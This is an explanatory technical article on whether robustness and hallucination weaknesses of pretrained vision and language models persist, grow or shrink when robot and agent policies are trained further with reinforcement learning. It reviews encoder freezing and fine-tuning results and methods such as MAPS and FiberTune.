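# How weaknesses of pretrained vision and language models carry over into reinforcement-learning policies

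## How pretrained models enter a reinforcement-learning policy

A pretrained model, which many authors call a "foundation model", is a large vision or language model that developers train on broad data, such as text and images from the web, before anyone adapts it to a particular task. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to earn more of it. Engineers now build many robot controllers and software agents by training a pretrained model further with RL. Pretrained models have well-known weaknesses. They often perform worse when conditions differ from those of training, and they sometimes produce output that nothing in the input supports. RL may preserve, worsen, or reduce such weaknesses, or add new ones.

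The expectation that weaknesses persist goes back to a Stanford report. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, observed that developers were building most language systems on a handful of models, so a defect in one of those models would reach everything adapted from it. Critical systems that share a model could then fail together and for the same reason. This was an argument from how people build such systems, and it did not measure what RL does to a defect. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, gave the worry a name and a schematic definition:

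$$CI = g\big(D_{\text{down}},\ f(D_{\text{up}}, M, A_{\text{up}}),\ A_{\text{down}}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the pretrained model produced by training a model $M$ on data $D_{\text{up}}$ with algorithm $A_{\text{up}}$, and $g$ is the harm that appears once someone adapts $f$ with data $D_{\text{down}}$ and algorithm $A_{\text{down}}$. Under this definition, the harm depends on both the pretraining and the adaptation, and the paper's examples support this. Zhang and others found that fine-tuned models inherit adversarial and backdoor vulnerabilities about half the time. Qi and others degraded a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, so in that case the adaptation itself caused the harm. None of the paper's examples compares a model before and after RL.

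Pretraining can also help models handle misleading correlations. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) notes that biases can persist after fine-tuning, but it also cites work by Tu and others in which pretrained language models handled such correlations better because they learned more from the few counterexamples in their data.

Surveys of RL with pretrained models tend to present RL as a remedy for the models' weaknesses and to leave open whether policies inherit them. Moroncelli, Soni and colleagues (2024) reviewed 169 papers in *The Duality of Generative AI and Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* and described RL as a way to help robot models cope with unfamiliar conditions. However, they concluded that researchers have not sufficiently explored RL fine-tuning of these models or the models' failure modes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Era of Foundation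 Models* (2026) sorts the field into model-centric, RL-centric and hybrid approaches, and lists behavioural problems among the obstacles to reliable systems.

### From demonstrations to rewards

A robot arm with a camera might be instructed to put a carrot on a plate. At each step, the controller receives an image and the instruction and outputs an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or closing it. The policy is the function that maps what the controller receives to a probability distribution over its next actions. An episode is one attempt at the task. It begins with the carrot and plate in their starting positions and ends when the arm succeeds or reaches a step limit, say 80 steps. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if the carrot ends up on the plate and 0 otherwise.

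Engineers often build a robot policy from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. They first apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate recorded demonstrations by raising the probability of the action the human operator took for each recorded image. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA), such as the openly available OpenVLA. Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning then starts from a saved copy of this model, called the starting checkpoint. The robot, usually a simulated one, attempts the task, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

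*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL as the same kind of update, which raises or lowers the probability of an example according to a coefficient. In SFT, the examples come from a dataset that people selected, and the coefficient is always 1. In PPO and GRPO, two common RL algorithms, the examples come from the model's own attempts, and the coefficient depends on the reward. RL can therefore strengthen only behaviour that the policy already tries at least occasionally.

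### PPO, the KL penalty and GRPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO. In each round the policy gathers experience, and the algorithm then changes the policy's weights $\theta$ to increase

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

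The ratio $\rho_t$ is $p_t^{\text{new}}$, the probability of the action taken at step $t$ under the new weights $\theta$, divided by $p_t^{\text{old}}$, its probability under the weights that gathered the experience. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average result from that point, and PPO learns a separate value function to estimate that average. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Taking the minimum keeps the more pessimistic of the two terms, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over all the steps gathered.

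Suppose that closing the gripper at a certain moment had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective stops rewarding an increase once the probability reaches 0.12. For an action that starts at 0.001, it rewards an increase only up to 0.0012 in the same round. At that pace, the action would need about 25 rounds to reach 0.10, provided the policy tried it in every round. Clipping does make training more stable. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues reported an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

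Clipping restrains a single round, but many small rounds can still carry the policy far from the starting checkpoint. A second device holds it near a fixed reference policy, usually that checkpoint. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 with PPO on a modified reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

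Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $r$ the original reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes as how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference policy.

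The penalty has a direct bearing on inheritance, because the best possible policy under it has a known form, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two outputs, the odds after training equal the odds before training multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. If the reward does not distinguish a flawed output from a sound one, their odds do not change and the flaw carries over in full. Suppose instead that the reference policy prefers a wrong action by 9 to 1 and that the right one earns one more unit of reward. The optimal policy still chooses the wrong action 55 percent of the time at $\beta=0.5$, but almost never at $\beta=0.1$.

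*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which has no value function. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty in the objective instead of the reward.

### Three routes for a pretrained model's errors

A pretrained model can encode a policy's observations, provide the initial weights for RL training, or score the policy's behavior to supply the reward.

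An encoder is a network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers, and the rest of the policy works from those numbers alone. If two different scenes have the same encoding, the policy has to treat them alike, however much reward training it gets. If dimmer light changes the encoding of the same scene, the policy receives numbers unlike any it trained on. RL cannot correct either fault in the encoder while it is frozen. Chen and colleagues describe the underlying problem in CLIP, a widely used model trained on pairs of images and captions. Its training data contained few examples of many rare visual concepts, and chatbots built on its encoder fail to recognise them.

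Errors in the starting weights persist for a different reason. The starting policy determines which attempts RL can learn from. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, every reward equals the group average and the group provides no training signal. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) studies the problem in a toy setting, where an image classifier is pretrained on data dominated by a few classes and then trained by RL on common classes, rare classes or an even mix. The paper argues that pretraining leaves the rare classes poorly represented and that under some conditions RL barely changes the model's internal features, so rare cases stay underexplored. It hypothesizes that language models have the same problem. A result in *DeepSeekMath* is consistent with this hypothesis. RL made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce, improving the accuracy of a majority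 vote over many sampled answers but not the chance that at least one of them was correct.

In a driving experiment, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) used SFT to teach VLMs to reason counterfactually about what would happen if the car acted differently. This shifted the distribution of the models' outputs, and the shift remained after GRPO on two models, InternVL2.5-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But the KL penalty kept both models close to their SFT versions, so the formula above already predicts some persistence, and the experiment does not show what RL would do with a weaker penalty. The shift also came from SFT rather than the original pretraining, though either can introduce faults into a starting checkpoint.

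By contrast, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies agents whose stored knowledge conflicts with the evidence in front of them. The base models hedged between the two, as their training data did. After RL with a reward for correct outcomes, the models stopped hedging and followed the evidence when it should override their stored knowledge. RL can therefore reduce a weakness inherited from pretraining, as long as the model sometimes produces the right behaviour and the reward favours it.

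A pretrained model used as a judge can pass its errors on to a policy whose own weights never contained them. A reward model is a learned model that scores behaviour and supplies the reward. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from the same GPT-2 model that they were training as the policy, with a new final layer. They trained the reward model on human comparisons of GPT-2's outputs, but as RL changed the policy, its outputs became less like the ones people had compared. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped with summaries of online posts, where human raters preferred the resulting policy to the one trained without them 71 percent of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same shift as a standing problem in learning from human preferences, along with raters who prefer a fluent wrong answer.

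There is more direct evidence that reward models inherit weaknesses from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the choice of pretrained model family has a systematic, lasting effect on what a reward model favours, even among reward models with similar scores on RewardBench, a standard test. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment by Eisenstein and others that averaged several reward models to cancel their errors. Averaging helped more when each reward model came from a separate pretraining run than when all shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning, as one would expect if part of the error comes from pretraining.

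The routes can overlap. In a VLA, the image encoder is part of the starting weights, and RL may or may not update it. A policy and a judge built on the same pretrained model may also share a weakness, in which case the judge rewards the policy's mistakes.

### Distribution shift and hallucination

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. Test conditions are in-distribution if they match the training conditions and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides shifts in RL by the component that changes. In the carrot task, the starting state shifts if the plate is in a new corner, the dynamics shift if the carrot is wet and slips, and the observations shift if someone dims the lamp. The taxonomy also covers changes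 in the reward and in how software implements the policy.

Hallucination is output that the model's input or the facts do not support. A VLM hallucinates if it describes a fork when the image contains none. In robots, an action hallucination is an action that breaks physical or environmental constraints in the current state, such as a path that takes the gripper through the table.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in, so one can establish it without running the model. Finding a hallucination requires checking a particular output against the scene. Either can occur without the other. A VLM may report a fork that isn't there in a kitchen just like those it trained on. In dim light, an arm may close its gripper a centimetre short of a carrot. That is a failure under shift but not a hallucination, because the movement was possible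 and the output didn't describe an absent object. Shift can also cause hallucination, in which case both terms apply.

Robot models trained only on demonstrations already perform worse when scenes differ from their training data. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) tested two VLAs, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, with new spatial layouts, brightness levels, distracting objects and table textures. Both lost substantial performance, in simulation and on real robots. The paper attributes the losses to spurious features, which are image details that correlated with the right action in training but have no bearing on it.

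### Comparing the policy before and after RL

To measure such a loss, let $S_0(\pi)$ be the success rate of policy $\pi$ in normal conditions and $S_k(\pi)$ its success rate under a perturbation $k$, such as dim light. The drop is

$$D_k(\pi)=S_0(\pi)-S_k(\pi)$$

For software agents, *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* uses a similar measure, which is how much performance drops when a policy trained in simulation is deployed in the messier real world.

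Finding the source of a trained policy's weakness requires measuring how much performance drops in both the policy and its starting checkpoint, on the same tasks and under the same perturbation. The invented figures below show the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Checkpoint: normal / dim light | After RL: normal / dim light | Drop before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | 60% / 40% | 90% / 70% | 20 → 20 points |
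| Amplified | 60% / 40% | 90% / 50% | 20 → 40 points |
| Introduced | 60% / 60% | 90% / 70% | 0 → 20 points |
| Reduced | 60% / 40% | 90% / 85% | 20 → 5 points |

In the amplified case, the trained policy still does better in dim light than before RL, at 50 percent compared with 40. RL improved it in all conditions, but much more in those it trained on. Whether that is a problem depends on the use. $S_k$ is the relevant measure for a buyer who wants the best robot for a dark warehouse, while $D_k$ is more useful for judging how far results from a bright laboratory can be trusted.

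The measure can mislead when the checkpoint is weak. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time cannot drop by more than 5 points, so almost any capable policy trained from it will seem to have amplified the weakness. Dividing the drop by normal success helps, but it can change the conclusion. In the carried-over row, the loss falls from a third of normal success to about a fifth. With 100 episodes per condition and success rates near 50 percent, the standard error is 5 points for a single rate and about 10 for the difference between two drops, so a 10-point change in the drop could easily be noise.

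Hallucination is simpler to compare because one can measure the share of unsupported or impossible outputs or actions before and after RL.

### Why small errors matter in control

An error rate of one in a hundred may be acceptable for a language model describing images but too high for a controller, because a controller acts many times in a row. If each step carries a probability $p$ of a fatal error, such as knocking the target object off the table, and the errors are independent, the chance of completing $T$ steps without one is $(1-p)^T$. With $p=0.01$ and $T=80$, that is about 45 percent. To succeed 95 percent of the time over 80 steps, the policy would need an error rate of about 0.06 percent per step.

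Errors that are not fatal can be costly in another way. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of mistakes in a policy trained to copy an expert can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step (a different quantity from the $\epsilon$ in PPO) in the situations the expert encounters. Let $J$ be the total cost of an episode, with at most 1 unit of cost per step, and $\pi_E$ the expert. Then

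$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\epsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps. Once the arm has nudged the carrot to a place where no demonstration had it, the policy has nothing to copy and may keep failing. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=80$, the bound allows 64 units of extra cost. That is a worst case, but if the first mistake made every later step a mistake too, the expected number of mistakes would still be about 25 out of 80.

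Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, noted that on some problems the performance gap between the learner and the expert does grow quadratically with $T$, so no proof can rule out quadratic growth for plain imitation in general. Their method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover quickly from any single mistake, the gap then grows only in proportion to $T$. RL fine-tuning has the same advantage over plain imitation because the policy practises in situations that its own mistakes produce. But those situations still come from the lighting, objects and layouts of the training scenes, so a perception error that appears only in dim light may never occur during training.

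## Pretrained image encoders under visual change

In many controllers that work from camera images, only the encoder is pretrained. Let $\phi$ be the encoder's weights and $\theta$ the weights of the rest of the policy, which receives only the encoder's output.

Most recent encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector. Attention layers then update each patch's vector with information from the other patches. DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images, divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches, and its smallest version outputs 384 numbers for each. CLIP can also summarise the whole image in one vector, which has 768 numbers in the version discussed below. Convolutional networks, an older design, slide small filters across the image, so moving an object mostly just moves its features.

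An engineer who attaches a pretrained encoder to a new policy has to decide how much of the encoder to change. Freezing keeps $\phi$ at its pretrained values and trains only $\theta$. Full fine-tuning trains all of $\phi$ along with $\theta$, and partial fine-tuning changes only the last few layers of the encoder. A frozen encoder may lack details that the task needs, such as the exact position of a handle. Full fine-tuning can supply those details but can destroy features that matter only in scenes the robot never saw in training.

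### Frozen encoders: early results for and against

Early RL evidence favoured freezing pretrained encoders. In *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations*, Chen, Sax and colleagues (2020) used networks that predict mid-level properties of an image, such as which way each surface faces (surface normals) or how the scene divides into objects (segmentation). They froze each network and used TD3, an RL algorithm for continuous actions, to train a simulated robot arm's policy on the network's features. They then tested the policy with new colours on the table, floor or background.

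| Input to the policy | Reach a target: training / new colours | Pick and place: training / new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, encoder learned from scratch | 100% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
| The same, with random textures in training | 70% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| Frozen segmentation features | 100% / 88% | 100% / 92% |
| Frozen surface-normal features | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

In these experiments, randomising textures during training, a common remedy for visual fragility, helped a little with new colours but made the reaching task harder to learn. Navigation policies trained with PPO in a single simulated building were also tested on a wheeled robot in two real buildings. Policies with the better mid-level features completed about 70 percent of routes. Policies trained from pixels completed 40 percent, which was not significantly better than policies with no camera input.

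The simulated test was easier than it looks, because the mid-level networks had been trained on images from the arm's simulator. But the study does show directly that policies can inherit weaknesses from their vision networks. When the team compared earlier and later checkpoints of the same vision network, those that did better at their vision task generally produced better pick-and-place policies.

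These experiments used model-free RL, in which the policy learns directly from its attempts. In model-based RL, the system also learns a world model, a network that predicts an action's outcome and reward, and uses the predictions to plan or to train the policy. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) put frozen encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and several built for robotics, into two model-based systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. They varied colours, sizes, objects and positions across ten simulated tasks, trained on 80 percent of the variations and tested on the rest. The pretrained encoders did not speed up learning, and an encoder learned from scratch did better on average than any of them on the held-out variations.

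To find out why, they examined the world models on one task, swinging up a pendulum. Agents with pretrained encoders predicted the next state about as well as the others but tended to predict reward less accurately. Task performance tended to be worse when error in predicting reward was higher (a correlation of −0.66), but it was only weakly related to error in predicting the next state (−0.22). Pretraining on general images involves no reward, so a frozen encoding may make it hard to tell a state close to success from one far from it.

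### Harder shifts and three depths of fine-tuning

*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) revisited this negative result with more severe visual changes and with fine-tuning. It used DreamerV3, whose world model combines the encoder's output with a recurrent memory to form a compact state $z_t$. A dynamics network learns to predict the next state before the next image arrives. A decoder reconstructs the image from the state, and other networks predict the reward and whether the episode will end. The policy trains on sequences that the world model generates. Since the encoder is part of the world model, fine-tuning adjusts it to reduce the world model's prediction errors.

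They replaced DreamerV3's own convolutional encoder, which has 5.1 million weights and is trained from scratch, with DINOv2 (21 million) or CLIP (88 million). They tested each pretrained encoder frozen, with only the last quarter of its layers fine-tuned, and fully fine-tuned. The learning rate for fine-tuned layers was one tenth of the rate for the rest of the system. Including the original encoder as the baseline, there were seven configurations, and they trained each one three times per task with different random seeds.

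In the first task, a simulated arm with a camera on its wrist picks up a household object and carries it to a green sphere. Training used four fifths of the objects and only the inner 80 percent of the table area. The easy shift used the remaining objects and placed them in the outer part of the table. The hard shift also replaced the light wooden table with a darker one. In the second task, a car drives on a four-lane highway among 40 other vehicles. It trained in bright, mostly sunny weather. The weak shift introduced cloud, fog and rain, and the strong shift introduced darkness with heavy fog or rain. Jones and colleagues call a shift "hard" if it changes something that stayed constant in training, so all the driving shifts count as hard.

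They scored each policy by its normalised return,

$$G_{\text{norm}}=\frac{G_a-G_r}{G_m-G_r}$$

where $G_a$ is the policy's average return, $G_r$ that of a random policy and $G_m$ the theoretical maximum. A random policy therefore scores 0, and a relative drop of more than 100 percent means that a policy has become worse than random.

On the original table, the encoder trained from scratch did best, and the pretrained encoders did better with more fine-tuning. The easy shift reduced the return of the seven configurations by only 4.7 percent on average, and the pretrained ones still trailed the from-scratch baseline. The new table texture reversed the order. The baseline lost 106 percent of its return, and both it and the fully fine-tuned agents did worse than random. In both cases, the arm tended to turn its camera away from the table. Frozen and partly fine-tuned encoders kept a high return,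 and partly fine-tuned DINOv2 lost the least, at 28 percent.

In the driving task, the baseline lost 79 percent of its return under the weak shift and 87 percent under the strong one. Fully fine-tuned encoders performed well under the weak shift but collapsed under the strong one. Frozen DINOv2 lost the least, 6 percent under the weak shift and 33 percent under the strong one. Partial fine-tuning gave the highest return under the hardest shift in three of the four combinations of task and encoder. The exception was driving with DINOv2, where the frozen encoder did best. None of the pretrained configurations learned significantly faster than the baseline.

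Jones and colleagues therefore reproduced the earlier negative result under mild shifts but found the opposite under severe ones. Fine-tuning cannot be the main reason for the difference, because frozen encoders also held up under the severe shifts. The kind of shift matters more. Schneider and colleagues tested new colours after training on many others, so training had already pushed an encoder learned from scratch towards ignoring colour. In the 2025 arm task, the table never changed during training, so relying on its wood grain did not hurt an encoder's performance until the test. Pretraining on varied images had already made DINOv2 and CLIP less sensitive to such changes. The negative result has broader support because it covers ten tasks, two algorithms and many encoders, while the positive one comes from two simulated tasks and one algorithm.

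### Why partial fine-tuning held up

To look for the cause inside the encoders, Jones and colleagues projected the states $z_t$ from normal and hard-shift images onto a two-dimensional map. For the baseline, the two sets of states formed separate clusters, so changing the table gave the policy unfamiliar states. For frozen encoders, the clusters overlapped. Deeper fine-tuning separated them more, though partial fine-tuning still left considerable overlap.

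They also measured how much each encoder had lost from its pretraining by using its features to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Accuracy fell considerably after partial fine-tuning and was very poor after full fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with return under the hardest shift (0.86 in the arm task and 0.92 in driving), but negatively with return in normal conditions (−0.50 and −0.22). These figures are rough because they come from only six pretrained configurations.

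Forgetting does not fully explain the results, because frozen encoders did not always do best. Jones and colleagues suggest that a robust agent needs both an encoding that stays stable when the scene changes and a world model that predicts reward well. Partly fine-tuned encoders had lower reward-prediction error than frozen ones and did better in normal conditions, though with some forgetting. This also addresses the 2024 objection that frozen features make reward hard to predict. In driving, DINOv2 lost more ImageNet accuracy to partial fine-tuning than CLIP did, which may be why its frozen version did better under the most extreme weather. Jones and colleagues tested only one partial setting, so we don't know whether a quarter of the layers is the right amount.

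Further training introduced the weakness here. With the same pretrained DINOv2 weights, the policy was robust when the encoder was frozen but fragile after full fine-tuning. The CLIP agents' attention maps suggest why. On the new table, the frozen and partly fine-tuned encoders still attended to the object the arm had to grasp, while the fully fine-tuned encoder spread its attention over the table. Jones and colleagues hypothesise that it had learned to use the table's texture as a cue.

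CLIP also passed on a weakness to the policies that used it. Agents with frozen CLIP drove much worse than those in every other configuration, even in clear weather, which Jones and colleagues attribute to CLIP's known lack of fine spatial detail. Partial fine-tuning reduced this weakness and put CLIP among the best configurations. However, some of the original gap may come from the set-up, because the CLIP agents received only a single summary vector, while the DINOv2 agents received a vector for every patch.

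### Which encoders are robust to begin with

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied what makes an encoder robust, using imitation learning instead of RL. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, they froze 15 encoders and trained a small network on top of each to copy expert demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They then changed the lighting and textures and added distracting objects.

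Encoders designed for robotics, some of them trained on large sets of video of people handling objects, did well in the training scenes but poorly after these changes. The best of them ranked seventh of the 15. For vision transformers, the property that best predicted robustness was how well the encoder's attention picked out objects, although nobody had trained it to do so. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index,

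$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where $A$ is the region the encoder attends to and $B$ the true outline of the object. It is 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they do not overlap.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which vision transformers would be robust. So was shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its outline rather than its texture, though it looked promising for convolutional networks. Success in the training scenes was also an unreliable predictor, since one encoder's success rate fell from 40 to 7 percent when the scene changed. The team also tested two encoders on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver under different lighting and in new positions. The encoder with strong object attention succeeded in four of ten attempts and the one built for control in none, but this is too few attempts to support a firm conclusion.

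Jones and colleagues found the same link between the Jaccard index and robustness (correlations of about 0.8), but the opposite result for ImageNet accuracy, which varied for different reasons in the two studies. Burns and colleagues compared encoders with different pretraining, where higher accuracy may reflect being better at classifying photographs, a skill the robot does not need. In Jones and colleagues' 2025 experiments, most of the variation came from fine-tuning the same two encoders to different depths, so lower accuracy mainly meant that more of the pretraining had been lost.

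### Erosion in vision-language-action models

In a VLA, both the image encoder and the language model that interprets the image and the instruction are pretrained. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) tested how much pretrained knowledge survives training on robot actions by comparing OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM, the VLM it was built from. Each scene contained a carrot and several boards showing, for instance, traffic signs or weather icons. The VLM had to say whether a named board was present and where, and the VLA had to put the carrot on that board. The last column shows OpenVLA after further SFT with a protective method described below.

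| Concept on the board | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Arrow direction | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Public-information sign | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Weather icon | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% | 42% |

Part of each gap could come from the robot task, since moving a carrot is a different test from answering a question. To limit this, the team kept the carrot where the arm could reliably grasp it. The score for colour did not change, which suggests that the movement itself was not the main obstacle. Robot data often contain instructions that mention colours but rarely any that mention weather icons, which is consistent with the model losing knowledge that action training did not use.

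In a second test, Kachaev and colleagues found a smaller loss in the visual features themselves. They trained a simple classifier on features from OpenVLA's visual layers, and ordinary SFT on a new task reduced the classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories from 79.9 to 77.5 percent. The loss may therefore be greater in the layers that connect vision with language.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FIBERTUNE*, offer an explanation of why action training would have this effect. Let $h$ be the part of the network that turns visual features $R$ into an action. For a small change $\Delta R$,

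$$h(R+\Delta R)\approx h(R)+J\,\Delta\bar r$$

where $\Delta\bar r$ is the change averaged over the image patches and $J$ describes how the action responds to it. If $J\,\Delta\bar r=0$, the action stays the same and so does the training loss. A red block and a green block in the same place call for the same movement. Training on that movement gives the network no reason to keep the two colours apart in its features, and other pressures in training can merge them. The cost appears later, when an instruction or a new scene makes the difference matter.

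Lin and colleagues make this argument for SFT, but it should also apply to RL with PPO or GRPO, since those objectives also depend on the network only through its action probabilities. Adding a KL penalty does not change this, because the penalty compares action probabilities, not features. In DreamerV3, the encoder also has to support image reconstruction, which rewards visual detail, yet full fine-tuning still made the encoder fragile. Preserving the details of training scenes is evidently not enough to keep an encoding stable in new ones.

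### Methods that preserve the pretrained representation

*Don't Blind Your VLA*, *FIBERTUNE*, *MAPS* and *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* each propose a way to limit this erosion in VLAs, but they test their methods only with SFT, not RL.

Freezing pretrained weights is the simplest way to protect them, but it has given contradictory results for VLAs. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small VLA on demonstrations while freezing different parts of it. The VLA's image encoder combines DINOv2 with SigLIP, a network that links images to text. The table gives average success rates in SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, on the four training tasks and on tests with new surroundings, objects and object types. The tests use a different mix of tasks, so the difference between the two columns does not measure the drop in performance.

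| Part held at or near its pretrained weights | Training tasks | Changed scenes and objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning) | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| DINOv2 frozen | 30.5% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP frozen | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| Both image encoders frozen | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Language model frozen | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| All parts pulled back equally | 26.5% | 13.6% |
| MAPS | 30.0% | 35.8% |

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, likewise got 0 percent when they froze the entire pretrained VLM and trained only the new parts that produce actions. A VLM has never had to represent robot movements, so the language layers apparently have to change. Kachaev and colleagues got a result that does not fit. They froze only OpenVLA's visual encoder, and success fell to between 1 and 5 percent. They attribute this to a mismatch between the frozen features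 and the rest of the model as it changed, but the same mismatch should have hurt the small VLA too. Their experiment differed in that it started from a VLA already trained on robot data and updated the model through small added weight matrices (LoRA). Either difference could be responsible, and nobody has separated their effects.

MAPS replaces freezing with a pull of varying strength towards the pretrained weights. After each ordinary training step produces new weights $\tilde\theta_t$ for a layer, the method may correct them:

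$$\theta_t=\tilde\theta_t-\lambda_k r_t(\tilde\theta_t-\theta_0),\qquad \lambda_k=\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k-1}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights, $r_t$ measures how much further the layer has just moved from them, and $k$ is the layer's position among $N$. The pull towards $\theta_0$ is strongest in DINOv2, weaker in SigLIP, and zero in the last language layers. MAPS applies it only when the gradient indicates that moving back would reduce the training loss.

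As the table shows, MAPS did much better than full fine-tuning or an equal pull on every part, but only about two points better than freezing DINOv2 alone. Its gains in changed conditions were smaller for two other VLAs on the same benchmark, from 8.7 to 17.1 percent and from 32.9 to 34.4 percent. On a real robot arm, with ten attempts per task, Huang and colleagues raised the average success rate from 40 to 72.5 percent in familiar conditions and from 22.5 to 52.5 percent with changed objects. MAPS therefore improved the policy in both conditions but did not reduce the drop between them, which was 17.5 points before and 20 after.

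The alignment method of Kachaev and colleagues constrains features instead of weights. It adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(P(h_j),z_j\big)$$

For each of the $n$ image patches, $h_j$ is the VLA's vector in a middle layer and $z_j$ is the vector from a separate, frozen "teacher" encoder. The function $P$ converts one vector size to the other, and the cosine is highest when the two vectors point the same way. $P$ has to stay fixed because a trainable $P$ could learn to match the teacher while the VLA's features kept deteriorating. In the experiments, training $P$ reduced the success rate on new objects and instructions from 61 to 54 percent.

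With 1,400 simulated demonstrations, alignment outperformed ordinary SFT in 12 of 13 changed conditions. Success rose from 49 to 61 percent with unseen objects and from 55 to 67 percent under strong texture changes. The exception was a test in which the object moved during the episode, where success fell from 23 to 20 percent. Aligning the middle layers of the language model worked better than aligning the visual encoder, which supports the suggestion that most of the damage is in those layers. But the method did not recover most of the knowledge that OpenVLA had already lost, and only colour and shape clearly improved (see the last column of the carrot test).

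FiberTune applies the same kind of alignment more selectively. During training, a simple linear model with weights $W$ predicts the demonstrated action from the visual features. The method then removes the directions that this prediction uses:

$$R_{\text{rest}}=R\,(I-P_W),\qquad P_W=W^\top(WW^\top+\eta I)^{-1}W$$

$P_W$ projects onto the directions that matter for the action, and the small constant $\eta$ keeps the calculation stable. Only the remainder, where the colours of the blocks might be stored, has to match the teacher. A further term rewards variation in the remainder along many directions, so that its information does not collapse into a few.

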